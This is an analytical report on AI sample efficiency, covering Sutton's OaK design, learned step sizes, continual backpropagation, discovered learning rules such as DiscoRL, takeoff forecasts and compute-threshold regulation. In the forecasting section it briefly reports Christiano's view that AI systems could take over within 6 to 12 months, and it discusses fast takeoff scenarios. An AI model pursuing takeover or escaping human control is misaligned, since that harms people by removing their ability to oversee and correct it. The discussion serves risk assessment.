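The lab's design is called OaK, for "options and knowledge". NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a talk by Sutton, lists three special features. Every component learns continually, every weight has its own learned step size, and the agent keeps creating new abstractions in a five-step cycle. For a household robot, the cycle might go like this:

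1. **Feature:** the robot's network develops a signal that is active when a door is open.
2. **Subtask:** the robot sets itself the goal of making that signal active.
3. **Option:** it learns a way of opening doors.
4. **Model:** it learns that this takes ten seconds and makes the next room accessible.
5. **Planning:** it uses that knowledge when someone asks for a cup from the kitchen.

Opening doors then gives the robot new experience, from which it can construct further features. *Rich Sutton’s OaK Architecture Summary* (2025), a blogger's notes on the proposal, lists two things that are still missing: reliable continual learning in deep networks and an efficient method for generating useful features. Every later step depends on both, so the full cycle hasn't been achieved yet.

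Some of the parts have experimental support. The learned step sizes go back to IDBD (incremental delta-bar-delta), an algorithm that Sutton published in 1992 and that *Learning to Forget* (2026) sets out in full. Ordinary training uses one step size for all weights. IDBD gives each weight wᵢ its own, αᵢ, and makes two updates after every example:

log αᵢ ← log αᵢ + θ δ xᵢ hᵢ

wᵢ ← wᵢ + αᵢ δ xᵢ

δ is the prediction error, xᵢ is the input to that weight, θ is a small constant, and hᵢ is a fading record of recent changes to the weight. If the new correction points in the same direction as recent ones, the step size grows. If corrections keep cancelling out, it shrinks. In Sutton's original test, only five of 20 inputs mattered, and their effects reversed from time to time. IDBD learned large step sizes for those five and tiny ones for the rest, which reduced the average squared error from about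 3.5 to about 1.5. The learner had worked out for itself which inputs deserved attention. But this was a linear model with 20 weights, and Oak Lab hopes for the same effect in one with a trillion.

Continual backpropagation deals with a different failure, in which a network that learns one task after another may not only forget old tasks but also gradually lose its ability to learn new ones. Dohare, Sutton and colleagues demonstrated this loss of learning ability in a 2024 *Nature* paper. They trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of object apart in photographs. With ordinary training, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about as low as a linear model's.

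Their remedy gives each unit in the network a usefulness score, which is a running average of

|h| × Σ |w|

where h is the unit's output and the sum is over its outgoing weights w. Every so often, the algorithm replaces one of the least useful units with a fresh random one. The new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so that it doesn't disturb the rest of the network, and the algorithm leaves it alone until it has had time to become useful. Networks with this change went on learning throughout the series. The method also helped a simulated four-legged robot to keep adapting as the friction of the ground changed. BBF's periodic resets are a cruder treatment of the same problem.

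In an interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton called forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The 2024 experiments don't establish that, because they mainly measured how well networks learned new tasks rather than how well they retained old ones. Replacing little-used units might even erase a skill an agent hasn't needed for a while.

The usual protection against forgetting is to store old experience and replay it. Oak Lab's algorithms do neither, according to *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (2026). Deep reinforcement learning used to fail under that restriction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Without Experience Replay, Target Networks, or Batch Updates* (2024) introduced algorithms that learn reliably even though they use each sample once and then discard it. In Atari games and simulated robot control, they roughly matched the sample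 efficiency of methods that store data.

Matching those methods was an achievement, but Atari agents became sample-efficient largely by learning from each experience many times, up to 256 times in BBF's case. An agent that never replays experience gives up that advantage. Oak Lab could therefore cut computation and energy use while still needing as many samples as today's methods, or more.

Any saving in samples would more likely come from better-chosen experience. Sutton told the Chinese news outlet Yicai in July 2026 that babies move on from a toy once they have nothing more to learn from it, and that agents could similarly reward themselves for learning progress. He is also involved in a "robot kindergarten" in Beijing, where engineers are developing robots sturdy enough for months of trial and error.

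The most distant goal is a trillion-weight agent that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts. Today's fastest memory uses very roughly 4 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) to deliver one bit. Reading a trillion 16-bit weights once would take about 64 joules, which is more than three seconds' worth of energy at 20 watts, before the agent had calculated anything. Sutton acknowledges the problem and proposes highly parallel, brain-like hardware in which data stay where they are. An agent that used only a small part of its network at a time would also need less energy. Both are plans, and the energy target gives little indication of how many samples such an agent would need.

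David Silver, a former student of Sutton's who led the AlphaGo project, has started a company along similar lines called Ineffable Intelligence, according to the Chinese technology site IT168. His last major work at Google DeepMind, an attempt to automate the design of reinforcement learning, gives some idea of the company's approach.

### Learning the learning rule

People wrote the formulas for DQN's target and GRPO's group average. DiscoRL, which Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) describe in *disco rl* and in an article in *Nature*, replaces such formulas with a neural network. The system has two loops.

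In the inner loop, an agent plays a game. The rule network reads the agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and outputs targets for what the agent should have done and predicted. The agent's weights θ then move towards those targets. Some of the predictions have no fixed meaning, so the rule can use them for whatever helps learning. In the outer loop, training adjusts the weights η of the rule network so that agents earn more reward after learning from it:

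inner loop: θ ← θ − α ∂L(θ, η)/∂θ

outer loop: η ← η + β ∂J(θ)/∂η

L is the loss that the rule defines, J is the agent's average reward, and α and β are step sizes. The agent's final weights depend on η through every inner update, so the outer loop has to trace the rule's effect through all of those updates. The rule starts out random, and agents learn nothing from it at first. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) tested an earlier version of the idea. It trained a rule only on toy problems, and agents using that rule could still learn to play Atari games. *AutoHebb* (2026) uses the same two loops for networks whose connections change during use.

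DeepMind discovered one rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games, and another, Disco103, on those games plus two more collections of games and 3D environments. The researchers then froze the rules and used them to train new agents. Disco57 did well on both of the collections not used to discover it. Oh and colleagues report that the rules beat or competed with the best existing methods on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, three games not used to discover either rule. More varied training games produced better rules.

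This is good evidence that a machine can find a general learning rule, but weak evidence about learning from little experience. In the Atari tests each agent had 200 million steps, at least 500 times as much as the two-hour test allows. Discovery also used about 600 million steps per game, or 34 billion in total, before Disco57 reached its best form. If a rule cut training from 200 million steps to 20 million, it would save 180 million steps per task and make up for the steps used in its discovery after about 190 tasks. That would be well worth doing for a rule that worked almost everywhere.

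An independent test gave mixed results. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) trained small networks for 4 million steps on six tasks, using Disco103, ordinary DQN and a new rule of the same name as the paper. The table gives average final scores (higher is better).

| Task | GREMLIN before training | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| Lunar Lander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
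| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

DQN, a method from 2015, beat Disco103 on four of the six. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Disco103, because DeepMind developed it with larger networks that learned from images, while the agents here received only short lists of numbers. Gaspard discovered GREMLIN in only 225 million steps, on 16 games generated by random neural networks. It still improved on the untrained rule in all 26 games of the study. If useful rules can be discovered on generated games, the supply of training games is practically unlimited. It is not yet known whether a longer run would produce a competitive rule.

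In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) tested Disco103 on team tasks, which it was not designed for. In a cooperative cooking game, agents trained with it scored 9.96 points with unfamiliar partners, compared with 2.99 for agents trained with a standard method. In a short navigation task, however, the agent's own contribution got slightly worse, and the team's score rose only because its partner improved by more.

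Language models can also look for better rules by rewriting the code of existing ones. In Li, Ge and colleagues' *RLDiscover* (2026), a language model proposes changes to five parts of an algorithm, first one at a time and then together, and short training runs eliminate most of the candidates. The resulting programs beat the researchers' own basic implementations in all 26 combinations of task and algorithm, with median gains of 32 to 84% depending on the algorithm. When the search started from good open-source implementations, the median gain on nine tasks was only 2.6%, so much of the larger gain probably came from rediscovering improvements that careful engineers already use.

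The largest gain in that study, 363-fold, was on a task where the original program had learned almost nothing. Such results are fragile. On a similar task, one evolved program scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9 in three runs, so it learned the task only once. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) searches over complete update rules. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* describes how DeepMind used its AlphaEvolve system to find new algorithms for games with hidden information.

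These studies test their rules on games and simulated control, and doing the same with language models would be expensive. To evaluate a rule, the outer loop has to train agents with it. A full training run can take just hours for a small game-playing network, but could cost millions of dollars for a large language model. A company might discover a rule on small models and hope it works on large ones, but the history of the transformer suggests that small experiments can be a very poor guide to which methods will matter at scale.

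### The case for keeping the present recipe

Vedder expects the recipe for language models to work for robots too, without a new kind of learning. One sign is that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can control robots on basic tasks without special training. Vedder attributes this to pretraining on first-person recordings of people's activities and recordings of remote-controlled robots.

Imitation alone leaves robots unreliable, and people can't correct a robot's mistakes on every new task. Vedder proposes recreating real situations in a conventional physics simulator, letting the robot practise there, and transferring the result back to the real machine. OpenAI showed in 2019 that something like this can work. It trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube using about 13,000 years of simulated experience. The real hand then succeeded 60% of the time on simpler scrambles, which took 15 rotations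 to undo, and 20% on the hardest, which took 26. The training used far more experience than a person would need, but simulated experience was easy to generate.

Companies are still scaling up their current methods for training language models. In *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) estimates that leading developers now train agents in about a million environments, and that reinforcement learning on balance uses more computation than pretraining. A model called Beam was pretrained for less than four weeks on 6,144 processors, then trained with reinforcement learning for four weeks on 10,500 processors, using more than 100 million episodes. Developers that can run this many episodes have less need for methods that learn from fewer.

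Sutton and Javed reply that the world is too complex for any simulator, and Sutton calls synthetic data "a big mistake". Jin (2026), in *Why General-Purpose Robots Cannot Be Pretrained*, also argues for scaling up robots' own experience. The objection to simulators is weaker for tasks such as walking or moving solid objects, where a simulator needs to get only a few physical properties roughly right. Cloth, liquids and above all people are harder to simulate, and no physics engine can reproduce a negotiation or a hospital ward. Vedder's approach may therefore be enough for many robots but not for agents that do open-ended work. Even if it succeeded completely, it wouldn't be a paradigm shift in sample efficiency, because it would make samples easier to obtain without reducing the number needed.

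### Results that would settle the matter

A convincing world model would let an agent learn real tasks that last hours or days mostly by practising inside the model. The agent would have to perform as well as another with the same pretraining and ten times as many real attempts, on work that neither had practised. Better Atari scores would add little evidence, since researchers have known for years that this method works on Atari games.

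Oak Lab's programme needs a longer test. One agent would have to learn for months in a changing environment without separate training runs, remember its old skills, and master each new task with a tenth of the samples a fresh copy would need. The test should also include, for comparison, an agent that stores and replays its experience. Otherwise, a success might show only that continual learning is possible.

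A discovered rule would have to train a large language model in both programming and mathematics with a tenth of the episodes that well-tuned GRPO uses. This would be the easiest of these results to check, because the developers could publish the frozen rule and others could test it on their own models within weeks.

Vedder's prediction would come true if robots trained only in simulators worked reliably in homes that nobody had simulated, without people correcting them on each new task. Robotics companies would then have little reason to pay for the alternatives, even if they could work.

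## Whether better sample efficiency would bring fast capability gains

If one of these methods cut the number of attempts tenfold or a hundredfold, how much faster AI improved would depend on what had been slowing it down. Learning is already quick where attempts are short and a company can run thousands at once. But when each attempt takes months, a large gain in sample efficiency could make an impossible project practical.

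### When fewer attempts save time

A rough formula gives the time a learner needs:

learning time = episodes needed × time per episode ÷ episodes run in parallel

The table applies it to three made-up skills.

| Skill | Episodes needed | Time per episode | Episodes in parallel | Learning time | After a 100-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a type of software bug | 1,000,000 | 10 minutes | 10,000 | 17 hours | 10 minutes |
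| Running a type of laboratory experiment | 10,000 | 1 week | 20 | 9.6 years | 5 weeks |
| Choosing products that still sell after six months | 10,000 | 6 months | 100 | 50 years | 6 months |

With the efficiency gain, the company spends less on computation for the coding skill but gets its better model less than a day sooner. The other two skills, which were out of reach, become feasible.

The last column is optimistic because learners usually need several rounds of trying, seeing the results and adjusting. It assumes that after the 100-fold gain, the product chooser launches 100 products at once and learns all it needs from that single round. If it needs five rounds, it takes two and a half years, and launching more products in parallel doesn't shorten that.

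Running more episodes in parallel can replace sample efficiency up to that point. With 10,000 launches at once instead of 100, learning the product skill also takes six months with the same algorithm. A company whose model works for thousands of businesses could get that many attempts as a by-product, if its customers share the results. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* discusses an essay in which Patel argues that once AI can learn on the job, pooling the experience of all its copies might cause an intelligence explosion even without better algorithms.

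Reducing the number of attempts would also save a limited amount of money, because companies would still have to pay to build training environments. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) guesses that one long attempt at a hard software task costs $0.10 to $1, and that a model might make 100 to 1,000 attempts at each task. That comes to $10 to $1,000 of computation per environment, and companies could reasonably spend a similar amount on building it. If an environment costs $1,000 to build and $1,000 to use, a 100-fold cut in attempts lowers the total from $2,000 to $1,010. Larger savings would require a learner that also needs fewer environments.

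Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, also estimated that a fourfold increase in effective computation was worth about half a year of progress at the 2025 rate. By that estimate, a method that cut the computation needed for all of training by a factor of ten would be worth about ten months. If reinforcement learning accounts for half the computation and the method cuts only that half by a factor of ten, the total falls by a factor of 1.8, which is worth less than three months. These figures leave out the most important benefit, which is that AI could learn skills it otherwise couldn't, like the second and third in the table.

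### Byrnes's case for a sudden takeoff

Byrnes expects a much bigger effect, because he has in mind a new kind of AI rather than a better way to train language models. Starting from the argument that the human cortex runs a powerful and fairly simple learning algorithm, he made three estimates in 2025 about an AI built on a similar one:

1. Training it to human level from random weights would take about a thousandth of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-4. One gaming processor might manage that in many months.
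2. Getting from the first version that seems at all relevant to human-level AI to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research. By superintelligence he means AI that works things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field.
3. The same passage would take at most two years of calendar time. It might take almost none, if a single training run went past both points.

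He guessed that this kind of AI was 5 to 25 years away. The takeoff he describes doesn't require AI to improve itself, although self-improvement could shorten it further.

The second estimate is the most unusual. By Byrnes's account, the 2025 scenario *AI 2027* puts the research needed for similar progress at millions of person-years. Byrnes thinks the estimates differ because language models acquire much of human ability by copying human text, and developers then have to work hard for each step beyond it. A brain-like AI would be more like AlphaZero, which began with random play. Reaching human level was the hard part, and continuing the same process took it well beyond. Developers of a brain-like AI could also enlarge it, speed it up, copy it and let the copies share what they had learned.

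AlphaZero is a favourable example, however, because it had a perfect simulator of each game. It played tens of millions of games against itself, each so quick that the time per episode in the learning-time formula was close to zero. An AI learning to run a company or develop a drug would have no such simulator, so its progress beyond human level could be much slower than AlphaZero's.

### Fewer samples, more computation

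A thousandth of GPT-4's training compute is about 2 × 10²² operations. Ten standard 2025 data-centre processors, each running at roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, could do that in about three weeks at full speed. Byrnes expects researchers to use equipment of about this size, which is inexpensive and widely available. His figure is about one-fifteenth of the rough estimate for a human lifetime given earlier, but both are so uncertain that they hardly conflict.

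The best objection is that most known ways of saving samples, including world models, repeated updates and Experience Distillation, use more computation. The same trade-off appears in pretraining. In 2025, Yang and colleagues found pairs of related documents in a fixed collection of text, trained a model to write one from the other, and used it to produce extra training text. The extra text produced up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that 20 times as much original text would have produced. But finding the pairs, training the model and generating the text all took additional computation.

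One critic of Byrnes's views concludes from such results that training a human-level AI will probably take at least 1,000 times more computation than the best consumer processor can supply. Memory could be a similar problem. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses corresponds to a one-byte weight, the network needs 100 terabytes. A top gaming processor in 2025 had 32 gigabytes, so it would take about 3,000 of them just to hold the weights. Byrnes doesn't accept this comparison, because he thinks much of the brain's physical detail does no useful computing.

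Some methods save both samples and computation. Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a language model on 160 million tokens from simple grid simulations, each with a hidden rule that the model had to infer. The model then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as one without that preparation, and it did better than one prepared on ten times as many tokens of web text. The transformer saved much more computation than this method does.

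The critic expects developers to run out of such double savings as methods improve. That is reasonable for variations on today's methods, but Byrnes is talking about an algorithm nobody has found. The pattern among known methods makes his estimate less likely but doesn't refute it. The pattern is stronger evidence about the candidates that exist in 2026, nearly all of which would need a lot of computation to produce a large gain.

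### Would weaker versions come first?

Christiano's argument for gradual progress applies to the second estimate. Developers can enlarge, speed up or copy a mediocre learner before they have a human-level one, and the extra size or speed will make up for some of its faults. On this view, capabilities rise over years.

Byrnes replies that capabilities would rise gradually only if some bottleneck let the new AI do impressive things but kept it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work. He can't see what that bottleneck would be.

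At least two bottlenecks could plausibly slow capability gains. One is slow feedback, as in the laboratory and product examples. The other is scale, since the transformer's advantage grew as companies built larger models, which took years. Neither would necessarily hold back an AI that learned as well as Byrnes imagines, but his argument depends on both being weak.

The speed of capability gains may also depend on whether developers can add the new method to existing models. Suppose a crude version lets a pretrained coding agent learn from a third as many attempts. AI companies would pay for that immediately, and the world would see the method improve. If the method only works when training starts from random weights, a crude version is useless until it can do something that language models can't. That threshold rises as language models improve, so the new approach could remain obscure until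 it was already very capable. The methods for training language models described earlier can be added to existing models. Byrnes's brain-like AI would have to start from random weights, and Oak Lab's agents may too.

Even an important advance might not speed up progress. In an article about better training environments, Redwood Research points out that the steady trend in AI is the sum of many advances, including several that insiders thought were big enough to break the trend. Without them, progress would have slowed. The same reasoning applies to better sample efficiency. If effective compute normally grows fourfold every six months, or 16-fold a year, then one tenfold improvement a year is part of the trend. Redwood Research does allow for advances that break the trend, very roughly one a decade.

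This is a good reason to discount announcements of tenfold gains, but a weaker reason to discount a thousandfold gain, or one that lets AI advance in kinds of work where it had made little progress.

### Skills with nothing to practise on

The new AI would also have to learn whatever it needed within Byrnes's two years. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI systems get good at what they can practise, and that for most skills there is nothing to learn from. In Reed's view, programming is unusual because the text that programmers leave behind is the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet contains advice and commentary but no record of the steps. Nobody has published a large collection of successful fundraising rounds or peace negotiations, move by move, so even a learner 1,000 times as efficient would have no such data to learn from.

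Reed doubts that simulation can fill the gap, partly because an AI in a data centre can't tell whether it is really improving. Even in programming, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one benchmark. A simulator also can't contain information that doesn't exist yet, such as whether people will buy a product that no one has offered them. Reed therefore expects progress outside programming to depend on putting AI to work across the economy. He likewise doubts that isolated AI researchers could invent a perfect continual learner, because they would have no varied set of real problems to test it on.

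The argument is convincing for an AI that operates only inside a data centre, but sample efficiency becomes very valuable once the AI does jobs in the outside world. Byrnes gives the example of running a restaurant. To teach a language model the job, a company might collect emails and files from hundreds of owners or build a simulated restaurant. A new owner learns from the first few months of business. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person could do the same, and 1,000 copies in 1,000 restaurants could share what they learned.

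They would still have to wait to see whether customers come back. Reed's objection therefore doesn't rule out a takeoff within two years, but it makes one within a week hard to believe, except in fields such as mathematics and software where the AI can check its own work.

### Fast gains without a new learning method

Capabilities might also rise quickly with today's wasteful methods. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel points out that a company pays to teach a model a skill once and can then use it in billions of sessions. If the training costs $100 million and the model uses the skill 10 billion times, training costs one cent per use. Making it 100 times cheaper would save less than a cent per use. A model can therefore be worth training even if it has to read every public software project to become a competent programmer, though a person who needed that much training would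 never be.

This works for common tasks but less well for jobs where people face problems every day that are unlike those in the training data. Patel counts software engineering among these jobs, and he was willing to bet that demand for human software engineers would be higher in 2028 than when he wrote.

AI companies are also trying to automate AI research, and there is now some evidence of their progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computation and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

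Scores on the main measure, an index that combines many benchmarks, have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give between 1.1 and 2.9. Including models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do. METR is confident that faster growth in computation doesn't explain the acceleration, and guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it.

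Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. We would expect this if Reed's argument is right. It is also unclear whether better sample efficiency played a part. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. A redaction made for that reason would cover something like an unpublished learning method.

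Automated researchers could also speed up progress by choosing experiments well. If a model needed half as many experiments as human experts to answer a question, it could answer twice as many questions with the same amount of experimental computation.

Choosing better experiments is one of the few theoretically possible ways to learn from less data. Better models trained by familiar methods could choose experiments better. AI could then become more sample-efficient at research, needing fewer experiments to reach a conclusion, while its own training still needed as much data as before.

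### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts within days of METR's report. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it was historically. This is close to 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74).

All of the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. At roughly that point, a company would choose its AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

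They reached the 2027 date in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher expected |
|---|---|
| Their full model, restricted to runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending employees' estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

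None of these methods assumes a breakthrough in sample efficiency. They are less independent than they look, because several start from the same company's data and METR's report was the largest influence on the forecast. METR says it wouldn't be surprised if the true overall acceleration were 1.3, in which case the same calculation gives an AI-driven speed-up of only 1.2.

The group's record also suggests caution. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's forecasts had hardly changed. Even the most aggressive version of their model then gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as the one they now infer. Their original scenario was also too fast, at least at first. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they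 later raised to about 75%.

Other people have moved in the same direction. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Christiano, who has long argued for gradual progress, now expects very rapid progress soon and thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Progress can be gradual, in the sense that no one group makes a sudden leap, and still be very fast. Mowshowitz also lists many sceptics.

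### Would AI researchers find the new method?

Fast progress with today's methods could lead to a new, more sample-efficient method. Patel says the AI companies plan to automate AI research first, then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency.

In the debate over his earlier essay, Patel gave AI an even chance of learning on the job as well as people do by 2032. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave the same odds for the end of 2028. Kokotajlo had no particular method in mind, but he expected automated programmers to speed up research so much that an advance otherwise due in 2032 would come within months of their arrival. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought that current AI was worse than people at learning from each update and at judging its own work reliably, but he considered both to be differences of degree and said that AI was improving at both.

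Byrnes expected language models to help with the search only in the way that programming libraries, search engines and other research tools do. To explain why companies hadn't already found such a valuable algorithm, he compared finding it to proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that no one had proved despite a $1 million prize and the prospect of lasting fame. He wasn't sure that spending billions of dollars over a decade would have produced a proof either. He added that a proof can be very hard to find and still look simple afterwards.

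Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a four-page note on November 20, 2026, announcing the proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He and Claude Found a Riemann Proof*, 2026). By the next day, the communities that maintain the proof checker Lean and its mathematical library had expressed full confidence in the proof (News Made Clear, *Lean community backs Anthropic mathematician’s Riemann hypothesis proof*, 2026). Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 (Mowshowitz, *AI #196*, 2026).

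Byrnes's example now counts against part of his view. A language model helped to solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 167 years, which is more than one would expect of a tool comparable to a search engine. But the proof also supports his point that a very valuable idea can stay hidden for a long time and then appear suddenly. The first version of the proof was about 230 times longer than it needed to be, which gives some support to his remark about simplicity.

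A learning algorithm is harder to check than a proof. The proof assistant Lean can confirm every step of a proof, but researchers can test a learning algorithm only by training a model with it, and small tests can mislead. AI researchers may therefore find proofs much sooner than new learning algorithms. RLDiscover, for example, typically found only small improvements to good existing programs.

Byrnes's own estimate of the computation needed weakens this objection. If ten processors can train a human-level AI in a few weeks, a data centre with 100,000 processors can test 10,000 candidate algorithms at once. If that estimate is right, automated researchers would probably be unusually good at finding the algorithm, and might find it much sooner than 5 to 25 years from now. If the algorithm instead needs enormous training runs, the researchers can test only a few candidates at a time, and the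 choice of experiments becomes critical.

### Four cases

The possibilities differ in how quickly sample efficiency improves and how much computation the improvement needs.

| Case | Where capabilities rise fastest | Who could use the method first | Likely warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | Programming, mathematics and AI research | Companies with the most computation and training environments | Visible in benchmarks and in the pace of research |
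| Gradual gains | The same fields, then work with slower feedback | Most leading companies, at about the same time | Years of improving results |
| Sudden gain that needs large computation | Many fields at once, including some with slow feedback | A few companies | Months, while they scale the method up |
| Sudden gain that needs little computation | Potentially every field, as fast as feedback allows | Thousands of groups | Possibly none |

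Without a large gain in sample efficiency, capabilities can still rise very quickly on tasks where attempts take few resources and a program can check the result. If METR's estimate is right, this is already happening, and automated AI research could lead to a fast takeoff. Progress in medicine or management would be slower until companies had gathered enough experience from real use.

Gradual gains would look much like the Atari record, with sample efficiency doubling every year or so. After three doublings, the laboratory skill in the first table would take about 14 months to learn instead of almost ten years. Companies would move into such work field by field. The methods published since late 2025 fit the gradual case best, because each saves one kind of sample on some tasks and still needs more testing at scale.

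If a company got one of these methods to work across many tasks, capabilities could jump suddenly, though the jump would require a lot of computation. Many slow skills would become learnable at the same time, so the jump could happen even if no single skill improved overnight. The company would still need to collect real experience, and its competitors and customers would probably notice. The spread of RLVR suggests that competitors would catch up in about a year, or sooner if the company published its method.

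Byrnes expects the fourth case. It has the least direct evidence, since it requires an unknown algorithm that saves both samples and computation and has no useful weaker version. He estimates that tens of thousands of groups and individuals could train an AI with such an algorithm once they knew how. Automated researchers make both sudden cases more likely than when he wrote, because they can test far more ideas than people can, and ideas that need little computation are the easiest to test.

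## What risk assessments would have to change

Current assessments of AI risk mostly assume that a dangerous model takes an enormous amount of computation to train, that only a few companies can afford one, and that it stops learning before release. A large gain in sample efficiency could invalidate all three assumptions. Some effects would make AI safer, and several depend on whether the new method saves computation as well as samples.

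### Training compute as a sign of danger

Regulators can estimate how much computation a model's training will take before there is a model to test. The European Union's AI Act therefore presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also designate models itself, according to its 2025 guidelines (reproduced in PPC Land, 2025). Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

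President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, adopted the same threshold later that year. It counts the operations used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total.

Compute thresholds are based on the number of operations used in training, so better sample efficiency alone would leave them mostly intact. If the new method saves episodes by using more computation, a model trained with it is even more likely to cross the threshold. The exception is a skill, such as a type of laboratory work, that no model of any size could learn before because there was too little experience to train on. A model below the threshold might then learn it.

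A gain in compute efficiency weakens the rules directly. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a dangerous capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take fewer than 10²⁵ in about seven months to two years. A sudden hundredfold gain would put it below that level immediately, before anyone could change the law.

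The thresholds already have gaps. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), no existing regime imposes obligations on inference, although a model trained with 10²⁴ operations might match one trained with 10²⁶ if it does enough extra computation when answering. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that, under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of pretraining compute. A more sample-efficient learning method would let companies add more skills without crossing the one-third threshold.

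The obvious response is to lower the thresholds. Article 51 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the Commission amend its threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. But a lower threshold also covers more harmless models, and a low enough one covers computers that nobody monitors. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them would ban training above numerical limits, which range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The strictest has a separate limit of 10²³ operations for training after pretraining. It also requires oversight of training runs above 10²² operations and of clusters with more than 16 Nvidia H100 processors.

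Byrnes estimates that training a human-level AI could take about 2 × 10²² operations on roughly ten processors. Such a project would escape even some of these rules, because the training run would be just large enough to need oversight but the cluster would be too small to attract an inspector's attention. If he is right, regulators can infer almost nothing about danger from training compute, and the risk rises because nobody knows where to look. A new method that saves only samples, not compute, would hardly change this part of the risk.

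### Who could train a dangerous model

Cheaper training helps both small and large developers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance.

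Pilz and colleagues adapted the idea from Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, who were writing about data. In one of their models, a learner that becomes a times as efficient performs as if it had a times as much data:

f_new(d) = f(a × d)

Here d is the amount of data and f is the performance that amount produced before the gain. The same formula works for money spent on computation. If a is 100, a company with $10 million can train a model that used to cost $1 billion, and a company with $1 billion can train one that would have cost $100 billion. The larger company is still ahead by the same ratio, so it will normally discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones.

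The best argument for concentrating oversight on a few large developers is that a capability appears at the leading companies before it spreads, which gives everyone else some time to prepare. How much time they get depends on how steadily efficiency improves. Suppose the leader spends 1,000 times as much as a small developer, both budgets stay constant, and both can use every new method.

| Improvement in compute efficiency | Time until the small developer can match the leader's current model |
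|---|---|
| 3-fold a year | 6.3 years |
| 60-fold a year | 1.7 years |
| 1,000-fold, all at once | None |

In the last case, the leader can immediately train a better model, but the small developer can reproduce today's leading model just as soon. If that model is just short of some dangerous capability, both developers might acquire that capability in the same month.

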